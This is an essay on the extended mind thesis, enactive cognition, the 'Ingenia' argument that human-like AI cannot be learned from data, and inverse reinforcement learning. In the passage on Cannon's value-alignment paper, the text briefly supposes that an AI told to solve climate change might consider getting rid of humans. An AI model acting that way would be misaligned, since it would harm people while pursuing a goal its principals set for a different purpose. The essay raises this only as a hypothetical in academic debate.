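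In the most influential objection, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accused defenders of the extended mind of inferring that an object is part of a thinking process merely because it is coupled to that process. The metal strip in a thermostat is closely coupled to the air in the room, since it bends as the air warms and cools, but only the strip bends. Otto's brain and notebook might likewise affect each other all day while the thinking goes on only in the brain.

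Clark replies that coupling is only part of the argument. Coupling matters because it lets the notebook entry play the role of a belief, and playing that role is what makes something a belief. It also doesn't matter that a notebook can't think by itself, because a single neuron can't either. This reply is good if one accepts functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of, but someone who rejects functionalism has no reason to accept the reply.

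Adams and Aizawa also looked for a difference in kind between brains and notebooks. One possible difference is how each gets its meaning. Ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas brain states presumably have meaning without any such agreement. Clark answered that some ordinary thinking also uses conventional symbols, as when someone solves a problem by imagining a diagram of overlapping circles.

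The other candidate is that human memory has quirks. People remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and notebooks have no such bias. A functionalist can answer that a creature without these quirks could still have a memory. The quirks matter to a modeller either way. A model fitted to Inga's pattern of forgetting would predict Otto badly, because his errors would come from things like lost pages rather than an item's position in a list.

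Some defenders have since stopped relying on a resemblance between external tools and the brain. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theories in which external tools matter because they complement the brain. Paper helps with long multiplication, for example, because it keeps digits that a person would forget. The quirks of human memory are no objection to this version, but the parity principle no longer supports it either. Its defenders still need another reason to call the paper part of the thinking rather than a very good aid to it.

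The parity principle is also easy to reverse. If a notebook on a table is not part of anyone's mind, we could argue that a device working in the same way inside someone's head would not be part of a mind either. We seem to need to know whether minds can extend beyond the head before we can choose between the two principles.

The weaker "embedded" view avoids the problem. Its defenders, such as the philosopher Robert Rupert, hold that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on its surroundings. This and related positions agree that a person's cognitive abilities change when their surroundings change, according to *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*. The embedded view explains the Tetris players just as well, without changing the meaning of "belief". Clark and Chalmers objected that it adds a step to every explanation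 of what Otto does, but that step might be useful for predicting his behaviour, because he can lose the notebook.

### What a log leaves out

For prediction, it makes surprisingly little difference which side is right. Let x be a person, b some behaviour, and e the tools at hand. Then

P(b|x) = Σ P(b|x,e) P(e|x),

where the sum runs over the possible sets of tools. In words, how often a person does something is an average of how often they do it with each set of tools, weighted by how often they have that set.

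A person might keep 95% of their appointments when they have their phone and 40% when they don't. If they have it 90% of the time, the rate in a log of their appointments will be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. A model fitted to the log will predict well as long as they have the phone that often. If they then take a job where phones are banned and have it only 10% of the time, the rate falls to 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5%, and the model's prediction is 44 percentage points too high. The person's rates with and without the phone are the same as before, so this is a distribution shift that affects only the tools.

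A longer log of the same kind would not help. It would look the same for a person who kept 89.5% of appointments with or without a phone, and the new job would not change that person's rate. To distinguish the two cases, the log must also record whether the phone was there. A fixed model with one rate for appointments with the phone and another for those without it would then be right both before and after the change of job, provided its inputs included how often the phone would be there.

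Recording whether people had their phones still leaves some problems. A log of 200 appointments would include only about 20 without the phone, so the estimated 40% rate of missed appointments would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the phone had never been absent, the log would contain no evidence about what happens without it. People may also forget their phones on hectic mornings, when they would have missed appointments anyway, in which case the 40% rate would overstate the effect of losing the phone.

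Nobody can record every tool, since e also includes wall calendars, colleagues and a partner's reminders. But the formula shows that omitting a tool does serious damage only if the tool makes a large difference to behaviour and its availability is going to change. If our imaginary person kept 90% of appointments without the phone, the new job would lower the overall rate only from 94.5% to 90.5%.

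A model's calculations are the same whether we count the phone as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The extended mind thesis does not imply that a computational model of a person is impossible. Clark and Chalmers even described the Tetris player with the button as having the "same sort of computational structure" as the player with the implant. If a belief is defined by the job it does, a program can represent that job wherever it is done, and Otto's notebook is much easier to copy than Inga's memory. The thesis means that a model has to cover more, and the difficulty is getting the data.

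This raises the question of whether a digital twin should copy the person with the phone or without it. A twin trained on the log would keep 89.5% of its appointments, which is not the person's rate either with the phone or without it.

Models that imitate human writing have a similar problem. People wrote much of their training text with help from reference books, search engines or editors. A model trained on the finished text learns what a person writes after looking something up, but not how the person looked it up. If the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, it may produce a sentence that has the right form but states the wrong fact. One remedy is to give the model reference sources to consult.

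### Chatbots with notebooks, and chatbots as notebooks

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, did this with Clark's own work. They divided 58 of his publications, almost a million words, into passages and stored them in a searchable database. When someone asks their chatbot, Digital Andy, a question, a program finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt of an ordinary language model, GPT-3.5. The model's weights stay the same, and the database serves as its notebook.

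Smart and his co-authors compared Digital Andy's answers with those of GPT-3.5 alone. When they asked who Otto was, the unaided model gave the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy described the man with the notebook. But the unaided model also got this right when they told it to answer as Andy Clark, so it had evidently learned some of Clark's work in training. They did not think this overlap settled anything. If Inga decides to use a notebook, it guides her as Otto's guides him, even if she could have remembered the address.

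They nevertheless concluded that Digital Andy does not have an extended mind, or even count as an extended computing system. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas a separate program does Digital Andy's searching and gives it the results. The paper notes that they disagreed about how much this difference matters, and that the conclusion is Smart's. The objection doesn't apply to models that decide when to search, as ChatGPT can now do with the web. The paper leaves open whether the theory should extend to such systems or apply only to living things.

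Whether a chatbot can be part of its user's mind is a separate question. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto accepts what is written in his notebook without checking it, which people should not do with a chatbot's answers. A sensible user's chatbot is therefore "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this gives careless users a better claim to extended minds than careful ones. The conditions allow this because they are about the role information plays in someone's life, not about whether it is true. Twin Otto's belief about the museum, for example, is false but still counts as a belief. A chatbot's answers also tend to fail the fourth condition, since the user has usually not accepted them before. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed for systems that add to a person's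 abilities without requiring automatic trust.

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, is more willing to count AI assistants as parts of their users. Zhao requires that the user and the assistant have adapted to each other over a sustained period, and suggests at least six months. The assistant must also perform the mental function about as well as the user did, including in new situations, and its output must feed into what the user does. An ordinary spell-checker does not qualify, even if its user has adapted to it. Neither do most of the files that people write to make an AI agent imitate a colleague, because these are only fixed descriptions.

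Zhao calls functionalism "non-negotiable" for this theory and adds his own hypothesis that if a mental function appears in behaviour a machine can learn, nothing hidden from behaviour is necessary for that function to work. This is a strong assumption, though a convenient one for anyone who has only behavioural data. Two different people can produce the same record, as in the appointments log. Zhao would presumably answer that more varied observations would tell them apart. That is true of the phone but much less certain for emotion or self-awareness, and he accepts that the hypothesis may fail for these.

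Writing assistants raise another difficulty. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) takes up a term that Barandiaran and Almendros introduced in *Transforming Agency* (2024) for thinking that a person and a language model do in close combination. "Midtended" means that this thinking falls between what a person intends and what a tool extends. Otto knows what he wants to write in his notebook before he writes it, but someone who types half a sentence and accepts a suggested ending may not have had a particular ending in mind. The finished sentence is recorded under that person's name, and it would be hard to tell afterwards how much of it was evidence about them.

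Noller, who regards language models as part of human agency, also reports criticism of the idea that people and their tools always work in harmony. One critic, Haraldsen, argues that many digital tools serve their makers' interests, which may conflict with the user's. A related worry for modellers is that a company can replace the language model behind an assistant overnight, whereas Otto's notebook stays as he left it. The user's behaviour might then change even though a log would show the same person using the same product.

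### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder challenged computational accounts in a different way in 1995, using an example from steam engines. A factory needs its engine to run at a steady speed even though the load and the steam pressure keep changing. One way to control it would be to measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and repeat. James Watt's governor does the job without following these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. If it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

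The angle θ of the arms follows the equation

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where Ω is the speed of the spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is a number for friction. At a constant speed the arms settle where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). With arms half a metre long, this is about 39° at 48 turns a minute and 57° at 57 turns a minute. The speed affects the angle, and through the valve the angle affects the speed, all the time and with no order of steps. Van Gelder argued that the governor doesn't compute, or even represent the speed of the engine, and that minds may be more like governors than computers. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, since the valve responds to it as a measure of speed.

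Van Gelder argued against the literal thesis that minds are computers. His argument doesn't refute the thesis that computers can model minds, because the equation has fixed parameters and any laptop can solve it.

When the governor works well, the engine's speed hardly changes as the load changes. In a log of load and speed, the two would appear almost unrelated, and a modeller who didn't know about the governor might conclude that load has no effect on speed. Without the governor, changes in load would make the engine race or stall. The records of people with good support could mislead in the same way, because they show few of the problems that the support prevents.

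### Two people on a line

Followers of the enactive approach think of cognition as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings and with other people. They reject the idea that the mind builds representations of the world and computes with them. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo applied this approach to social life in 2007, arguing that interactions can have dynamics of their own, which shape what the participants do and how they make sense of each other. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and be stuck for a moment in an interaction that neither wants. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the strongest version of this view, in which the essential social abilities of individuals result from interaction rather than cause it.

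Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart tested a simple case in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part, with the members of each pair in separate rooms. Each person moved a computer mouse left and right to travel along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever a participant passed over an object, a device tapped one of their fingers. The tap was always the same, so it did not identify the object.

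Each participant could meet three things. The first was the partner, and when the two met, both felt a tap. The second was a lure that stayed in one place. The third was a lure attached to the partner, 50 pixels away, so it made the same movements as the partner. A participant who touched this moving lure felt a tap, but the partner felt nothing. The researchers asked participants to click whenever they thought they had met the other person, and did not tell them how the moving lure worked.

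The participants did well, since 62% of clicks came when the two were within 30 pixels of each other, a range that covers only a tenth of the possible distances. The researchers also sorted the clicks by what had caused the taps in the two seconds before.

| Object | Share of taps | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
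| Fixed lure | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

The participants could not tell their partner from the moving lure. The last column shows that, for a given number of taps, they were at least as likely to click on the lure. If we leave out the fixed lure, the partner caused 78% of the taps but only 74% of the clicks. The participants succeeded, clicking on their partner almost three times as often as on the moving lure, because they met their partners far more often than they met the lures.

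The reason is that people who feel a tap turn back to find the object again. When two partners met, both felt the tap and turned back, so they kept meeting. When one person met the other's lure, only that person turned back, while the other kept exploring and took the lure away. Lenay and Stewart conclude that the pair succeeded at a task that the individuals failed. In their review of such experiments, *Perceptual crossing*, Auvray and Rohde (2012) likewise hold that live interaction can involve more than the sum of individual capacities.

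This is a fair description if "sum" means what we would learn by studying each person alone. If researchers had tested the participants one at a time, with recorded movements instead of a live partner, they would probably have found no ability to recognise a partner and predicted that the pairs would fail. But the explanation still relies on each individual's habit of turning back. A program can reproduce the meetings if it simulates both people and gives them this habit. Di Paolo and two colleagues had already shown something similar in 2008 with pairs of simulated agents. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* analyses the experiment with the mathematics of games, and likens meeting the partner to eye contact and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

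Individuals can also learn to recognise what the interaction produces. Lenay and Stewart repeated the experiment with 20 people, gave each object a different sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell), and asked participants to match the sounds to the objects. In the first session 65% matched all three correctly, and in the fourth 85% did. Someone who had already identified the fixed object would match the other two correctly half the time by guessing. *The Feeling Is Mutual* describes a later version in which participants also reported how clearly they perceived the other person. They tended to report greater clarity when both people recognised each other, but not when only one recognised the other.

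The experiment used few people and a very artificial task, so it doesn't show how much of ordinary social life works this way. But it does establish that a model of one person that treats everyone else as part of the environment can miss an effect that a model of two people captures. Most behavioural data consists of separate records for separate people. If those records don't show who was responding to whom, collecting more of them won't make up for the missing information.

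### Whether language is complete

In their 2024 paper *Large Models of What?*, Abeba Birhane and the psychologist Marek McGann applied the enactive approach to language models. They argue that claims about these models' linguistic abilities depend on two assumptions. The first, language completeness, is that a language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model can capture. The second, data completeness, is that data can contain all of a language. They reject both because they see language as something people do together and keep changing as they do it.

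Birhane and McGann give the example of "algospeak", the coded wording that people use on social media to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Nobody could have found this use of "unalive" in text written before people needed it. They also argue that language as people live it requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that speakers have something to lose. They say language models lack all three and conclude that such models, in their present form, cannot be linguistic agents as humans are.

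Proponents of this argument are right that text is an incomplete record of a conversation. The word "fine" can mean several things, depending on the speaker's tone and on what happened the evening before. If neither is in the data, no model, however large, can eliminate the resulting error. Audio and video recordings would reduce it, but would not make the model a participant. Lenay and Stewart's second experiment included a lure that replayed the partner's recorded movements but didn't respond to anyone. The text a language model learns from is similar, because the people who wrote it were not responding to the model.

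It's less clear that we can learn much from the argument about what models can do. Developers can train a model to predict the next word without assuming that language is complete, and the model can become good at this from an incomplete record. Once in use, a chatbot responds to the person it is talking to, so in that respect it is a real partner in the conversation. A frozen model can also pick up a new word from the conversation if the context makes its meaning clear enough. A critic can still object that nothing is at stake for the chatbot. That may be a good reason to deny that it is an agent, but we can't use it to predict which questions the chatbot will get wrong.

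The enactive view makes a stronger claim than the extended mind thesis. On the extended view, a program that did the right job with the right tools would be thinking. On the enactive view, thinking requires a living body with its own concerns, so such a program would not be thinking, and even a perfect prediction of what people do would leave out what makes it matter to them. This counts against treating a model as a copy of the process behind behaviour. To show that fixed models must also predict badly, defenders of the enactive view would also need to argue that people's bodies, tools and partners affect what they do in ways that no record could contain.

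Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* draws a practical conclusion from the stronger view. A machine told to solve climate change might consider getting rid of humans, because what matters to people doesn't matter to it. Most researchers try to prevent this by defining the machine's goal better, or by having it learn the goal from human behaviour. Cannon argues that things seem relevant to us because of the kind of beings we are, so we should make AI more like us, with a body and a place in the world. But people share all of that and still disagree about what matters, so similarity can't be enough. Cannon also acknowledges that an AI that shared our way of seeing problems might lose some of the advantages people want from AI.

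## Whether human-like ability can be learned from human data

Landgrebe and Smith compared their impossibility claim with Turing's theorem on the halting problem, but they had no proof like Turing's. Six researchers led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, have since published what they regard as a proof of a related claim (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They argue that training a program on human behaviour until it behaves like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation, and they call this the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, the fictional engineer in their thought experiment.

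Unlike most of the critics discussed so far, they grant that human cognition is a form of computation. If it is, at least one program behaves exactly as people do, because people are running it. The theorem is about whether an engineer could find that program, or a passable imitation of it, from examples of human behaviour.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free, unbiased examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program that behaves roughly as people do in new situations.

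To state this exactly, van Rooij and her co-authors write each situation as a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, B(s) is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and K is the greatest length of program that Ingenia can store. She has to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n),

where Pr is the probability over situations drawn from D. The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the score A would get by choosing behaviours at random. Ingenia may be unlucky with her examples, so she needs to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but they must stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. Functions like this are "non-negligible".

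Suppose a commuter can take the train, take the bus, drive or walk, and in any given situation people might do two of these. A random choice would be human-like half the time. If n is 100 and both ε and δ are 1/n, Ingenia's program has to be human-like 51% of the time, and only one training run in a hundred has to produce such a program.

The standard is deliberately low, so if even this problem is too hard, the messier problem that real engineers face is too hard as well. It's also an odd standard for human likeness, because it ignores how often people make each choice. A program that always picked the commuter's rarest choice would fully meet it but would be useless for matching averages.

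### The proof

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Trying every possible program is not tractable. There are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are tractable to check, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would give tractable methods for every problem in NP.

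The proof relies on an NP-hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a length limit k and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length, however slow, is right with a probability above

1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n at 10,000 and c at 1/2, the margin above one half is less than one part in 10³⁰. The problem is to say which of the two is true.

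These two cases are very different, but they are hard to tell apart because someone who fails to find a pattern can't tell whether it is missing or well hidden. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), Hirahara proved that distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, which settled a question that had been open for three decades.

The Ingenia theorem follows from Hirahara's result by contradiction:

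1. Suppose that a tractable method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so chance is 50%.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat the training and testing many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

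If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes produce a program that beats chance by a non-negligible margin, so running M enough times will find one. If no perfect program exists, every program M produces will score about 50%. A feasible number of tests can distinguish these cases, since a score of 51% on 100,000 fresh samples is more than six standard errors above chance. M would therefore give us a tractable way to solve an NP-hard problem.

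This is a contradiction only if NP-hard problems are intractable, which nobody has proved. The usual assumption is that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems with tractable solutions. Because the reductions here use random samples, the proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that methods using random choices can't tractably solve every problem in NP either. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto describes both assumptions as widely believed. It would be strange to reject the theorem on this ground alone, since much of modern cryptography would be insecure if these assumptions were false.

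### Decoys

The authors infer from the theorem that no existing AI system can have solved Ingenia's problem, because every such system came out of a procedure that finished in a reasonable time. They conclude that each one must differ from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and they call these systems "decoys". They expect any apparent likeness to people to disappear under rigorous testing, and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

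They apply this to whole abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to complete minds. They argue that dividing the work would not help, because engineers who could tractably model each part of a mind and join the parts would have a tractable method for modelling the whole. Two of the six, van Rooij and Guest, later went further in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI.

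They mainly dispute the claim by some AI companies that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can call it inevitable without a tractable procedure that is guaranteed to produce it. No company has such a procedure, but engineers often succeed without a guarantee. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet programs have found routes through tens of thousands of cities and proved that no shorter ones exist. A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and the case that someone needs to solve may be much easier.

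### Whose behaviour is it?

The most serious objection to the theorem concerns step 2 of the proof. Guerzhoy first circulated the objection in 2024, and it appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) summarises the objection and places it among other arguments about the limits of language models.

In step 2, M receives artificial data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which the paper that proves the theorem calls a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition. The contradiction arises only if M must also work on this data, which a method for learning human behaviour need not do.

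The proof depends on an ambiguity in D. Van Rooij and her co-authors describe D in words as the distribution of human behaviour, but their formal statement lets D be any distribution that Ingenia can sample. According to Guerzhoy, they have proved that systems like language models can't learn some functions that are easy to sample, given the standard assumptions. That is true, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those functions.

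Some data is easy to produce but hard to learn from, such as the output of a cipher. Suppose each situation is a random number, and the "behaviour" is the first bit of that number after encryption with a secret key. A short program that contains the cipher and the key predicts this bit perfectly. If the cipher is good, nobody without the key has a tractable way to beat chance, however many examples they see. A learning method that fails on this data might still learn what people say when someone thanks them.

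The proof would also rule out learning that programs already do. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, each with a label for the object in it. If we let s be a photograph and b its label, every step of the proof still works, so learning to label photographs better than chance would be intractable too. But programs have labelled ImageNet photographs well for more than a decade. ImageNet is also a sample of human behaviour in Ingenia's sense, since people chose the labels.

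Children are another awkward case, because they learn to behave like people partly by watching people. They are surely born with brains that pick up some patterns much more readily than others, but this is also true of every learning program, whose success depends on whether the patterns it picks up readily are the ones in the data. The theorem can't be used to determine whether they are, because it covers data with any pattern at all.

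The length limit creates another, smaller gap between Hirahara's result and language models. In Hirahara's "perfect" cases, y depends only on whether the sum of certain bits of x is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds such a rule quickly. Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program can express it. Writing the rule out takes about n bits, one for each bit of x, so a learner allowed a program of that length would have no difficulty. The cases Hirahara proved hard are therefore those in which the program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. Language models differ because their weights take up far more space than the prompts they read.

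Assuming that secure ciphers exist could close this gap, because the cipher example is hard even for learners with plenty of memory. The theorem would still be about arbitrary data.

### What would repair the proof

A repaired proof would have to identify a property of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. This would require a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. The definition would have to specify how human behaviour changes as situations become more complex, because tractability depends on how quickly the required computation grows. The proof would also have to account for the patterns that particular learning methods favour, or else show that no feasible method favours the right ones.

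Another approach would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to predict. For example, a person with a pencil and a secret key can encrypt a message, and no program without the key could predict the result. But no other person could either, so this failure wouldn't make a program less human-like. The proof would need a precisely defined kind of behaviour that people can learn from each other and programs can't.

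Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in their later article without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection. They concede in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not in every domain. A 2024 workshop report in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch site about language and literature, gives a more cautious version of the result, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether some reasonable assumption would make the problem tractable.

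Van Rooij and her co-authors could fairly respond that the burden of proof is on the companies. Guerzhoy's objection removes an argument that human behaviour can't be learned, but doesn't show that it can. Human behaviour has more structure than a cipher, but might still have too little for any practical method to learn it well. We have to find out by looking at what trained systems can do.

### Five kinds of impossibility

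The claim that a machine "can't" do something may have different meanings, which need different evidence. Guerzhoy sorts arguments about language models into five types by what they imply about human-level use of language.

| Claim | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program could do it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking involves the frame problem, working out which beliefs a new event affects |
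| Unlearnable | An efficient program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Unrepresentable | No setting of a language model's weights could do it | Comparisons of language models with simple word-counting models |
| Not computation | It isn't the kind of thing that a program does | The argument that text alone can't teach meaning |

The word-counting models in the fourth row, known as n-grams, choose each word based on a fixed number of words before it. They can't add numbers of arbitrary length, because some of the relevant digits in long enough numbers fall outside that range. Language models would have the same limit if they were n-grams, but they are neural networks, which can represent a very wide range of procedures. Guerzhoy therefore thinks many arguments that seem to be about what a network can represent are really about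 what it can learn.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 could not correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and argued that the task was beyond any model trained only on text. That argument has already failed a test, because GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do simple sums. Guerzhoy reads the original argument as a claim about learnability, based on an intuition from n-grams.

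Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the mind is closest to the third type, although they don't say how much data would be too much. The enactive argument that language needs a living body belongs with the fifth type.

Guerzhoy also raises a puzzle for anyone who thinks that producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so if the problem is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. A third possibility is that the problem is intractable in general but easy in the one case that evolution faced. Evolution also didn't have to work from recordings of human behaviour, whereas Ingenia does. The puzzle is therefore weaker evidence against the Ingenia theorem than the objection about D.

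A working system refutes claims of the first four types, at least for the ability it shows. It can't refute the fifth type, because someone who thinks language isn't computation can accept any performance and still deny that the machine is using language.

### The record in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of this question because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid of points one unit apart has 180 such pairs, and better arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that the greatest possible number grows only slightly faster than n itself. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, and the technology site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

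Progress on exam-style problems has been just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the level saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best systems.

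These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusions that van Rooij and her co-authors drew from their theorem. They wrote in 2024 that the performance of AI systems could not scale up to human level, but in mathematics it did. They might reply that mathematics is a well-circumscribed task, which their footnote about such tasks would allow. Mathematics is narrower than their own example of general intelligence, a chess player who wonders why an opponent stormed out and later puts the scene in a novel. But finding a new construction in geometry is less circumscribed than choosing among the legal moves in chess. If every task counts as well-circumscribed once an AI system masters it, no result could count against their conclusions.

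### Human text and checked answers

Only part of this comes from human data. Modern systems of this kind first learn to predict human text, which gives them the language of mathematics, its standard methods and many worked examples. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The checker might compare a final number with a known answer, run code, or verify a formal proof line by line. It rewards a correct solution even if no person would have thought of it.

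In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear comparison of the two stages. It took a model trained to predict text and gave it reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, without first training it on worked solutions written for the purpose. Before the reinforcement learning, the model solved about 16% of the 2024 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, on a single attempt. Afterwards it solved more than 70%, so by that measure most of the final score came from the reinforcement learning.

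But we can't simply separate what the two stages contribute, because the second depends on the first. If a model solves a problem on 15% of attempts, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed and give the training something to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is 0.0016%, so the training almost never has a success to reinforce. Learning from human text gets the model to succeed sometimes. AlphaZero could learn without human games because even random play at chess or Go eventually produces a win for one side, but random strings of symbols almost never produce a proof.

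The mathematical record is only an indirect test of the Ingenia theorem, because Ingenia learns only from samples of behaviour, while the systems that produced the record also learned from a checker. Their success therefore doesn't refute the theorem, even if we read it as being about people. The theorem doesn't limit these systems either, because they are solving a different problem.

The checker also helps explain why AI has done so well on problems that look intractable. If P = NP, every solution that is easy to check would also be easy to find. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes AI as having brought most of the benefits that people expected from P = NP without breaking encryption. We would expect this if the problems people care about have structure that a program can learn, and ciphers are designed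 to have none.

### Ability without likeness

The case for the theorem repeatedly uses the phrase "human-like or human-level", which combines two aims that can conflict. In Ingenia's problem, a program scores only if it does something that people might do in the same situation. If nobody would have found the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, a program that produced it would lose marks. The companies that van Rooij and her co-authors criticise mostly want ability, so they would welcome such a program.

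The same conflict appears in much easier problems. Suppose that 30% of people answer a question correctly, 60% make the same mistake, and the rest give various other answers. A program that always makes the common mistake will match 60% of people, while one that is always right will match only 30%, so the first is the better model of what a randomly chosen person will say. Training that rewards only correct answers would push a program away from the common mistake and towards the correct answer. A near-perfect score on FrontierMath is also very unlike human performance, since almost anyone given those problems would solve none of them.

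As with the commuters, matching people's answers would still not show that a program works the way people do. Van Rooij and her co-authors compare this to a sorted list, which doesn't show which procedure sorted it. The word "decoy" is a reasonable warning on this point, and the warning doesn't depend on the theorem.

High ability is not evidence that a model is unlike people. A capable model may solve a mathematics problem when asked for the solution, and describe the usual mistake when asked what most people would answer. To describe that mistake well, it must have learned which mistakes people make, which skill at mathematics does not provide.

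## What behaviour does and does not reveal about what people want

A wrong answer in mathematics is easy to recognise as a mistake because we know what the person was trying to do, which we don't know for most behaviour. Someone who takes the bus every day may prefer it, or may have misread the train timetable years ago and never checked again. An AI system that books this person's travel should distinguish between these two explanations.

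To infer a reward function from actions, inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The program uses this model to calculate how probable the recorded actions would be under each of many possible reward functions, and keeps the functions that fit best. For the reward models behind chatbots, the behavioural model is the softmax rule. If voters choose one of two answers 73% of the time and β is 1, that answer's score should be higher than the other's by log(73/27), or about 1.

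A program meant to give people what they want needs to infer their real goals, but some programs infer goals only to imitate people. An inferred goal can help such a program behave sensibly in situations the person never faced. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this goal doesn't have to be the person's real one, as long as it helps the program imitate them.

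### The same choices from different wants

The softmax rule multiplies the difference in value between two options by β, and only the product affects the choice, so commuters with very different values and βs can produce the same record of choices.

| Value of train minus value of bus | β | Share of journeys by train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The commuters in the top two rows both prefer the train, but one prefers it twice as strongly and chooses less carefully. An assistant that books travel for only one of them can ignore this difference, because the train is the right booking for either commuter.

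A program that weighs one person's wants against another's has to distinguish how strongly each person prefers an option from how consistently they choose what they prefer. In a logit model of choice between two options, the log-odds of choosing one equal the strength of the preference for it multiplied by β, which measures consistency. Suppose a couple can afford only one kind of season ticket. One of them takes the train on 73% of mornings, and the other takes the bus on 88%. If β is 1 for both, the preference for the train has a strength of about 1 and the preference for the bus about 2, so they should buy the bus ticket. But if the bus passenger's β is 4, that preference has a strength of only 0.5, and the train ticket is the better choice. A program that assumes the same β for everyone will mistake greater consistency for stronger preference.

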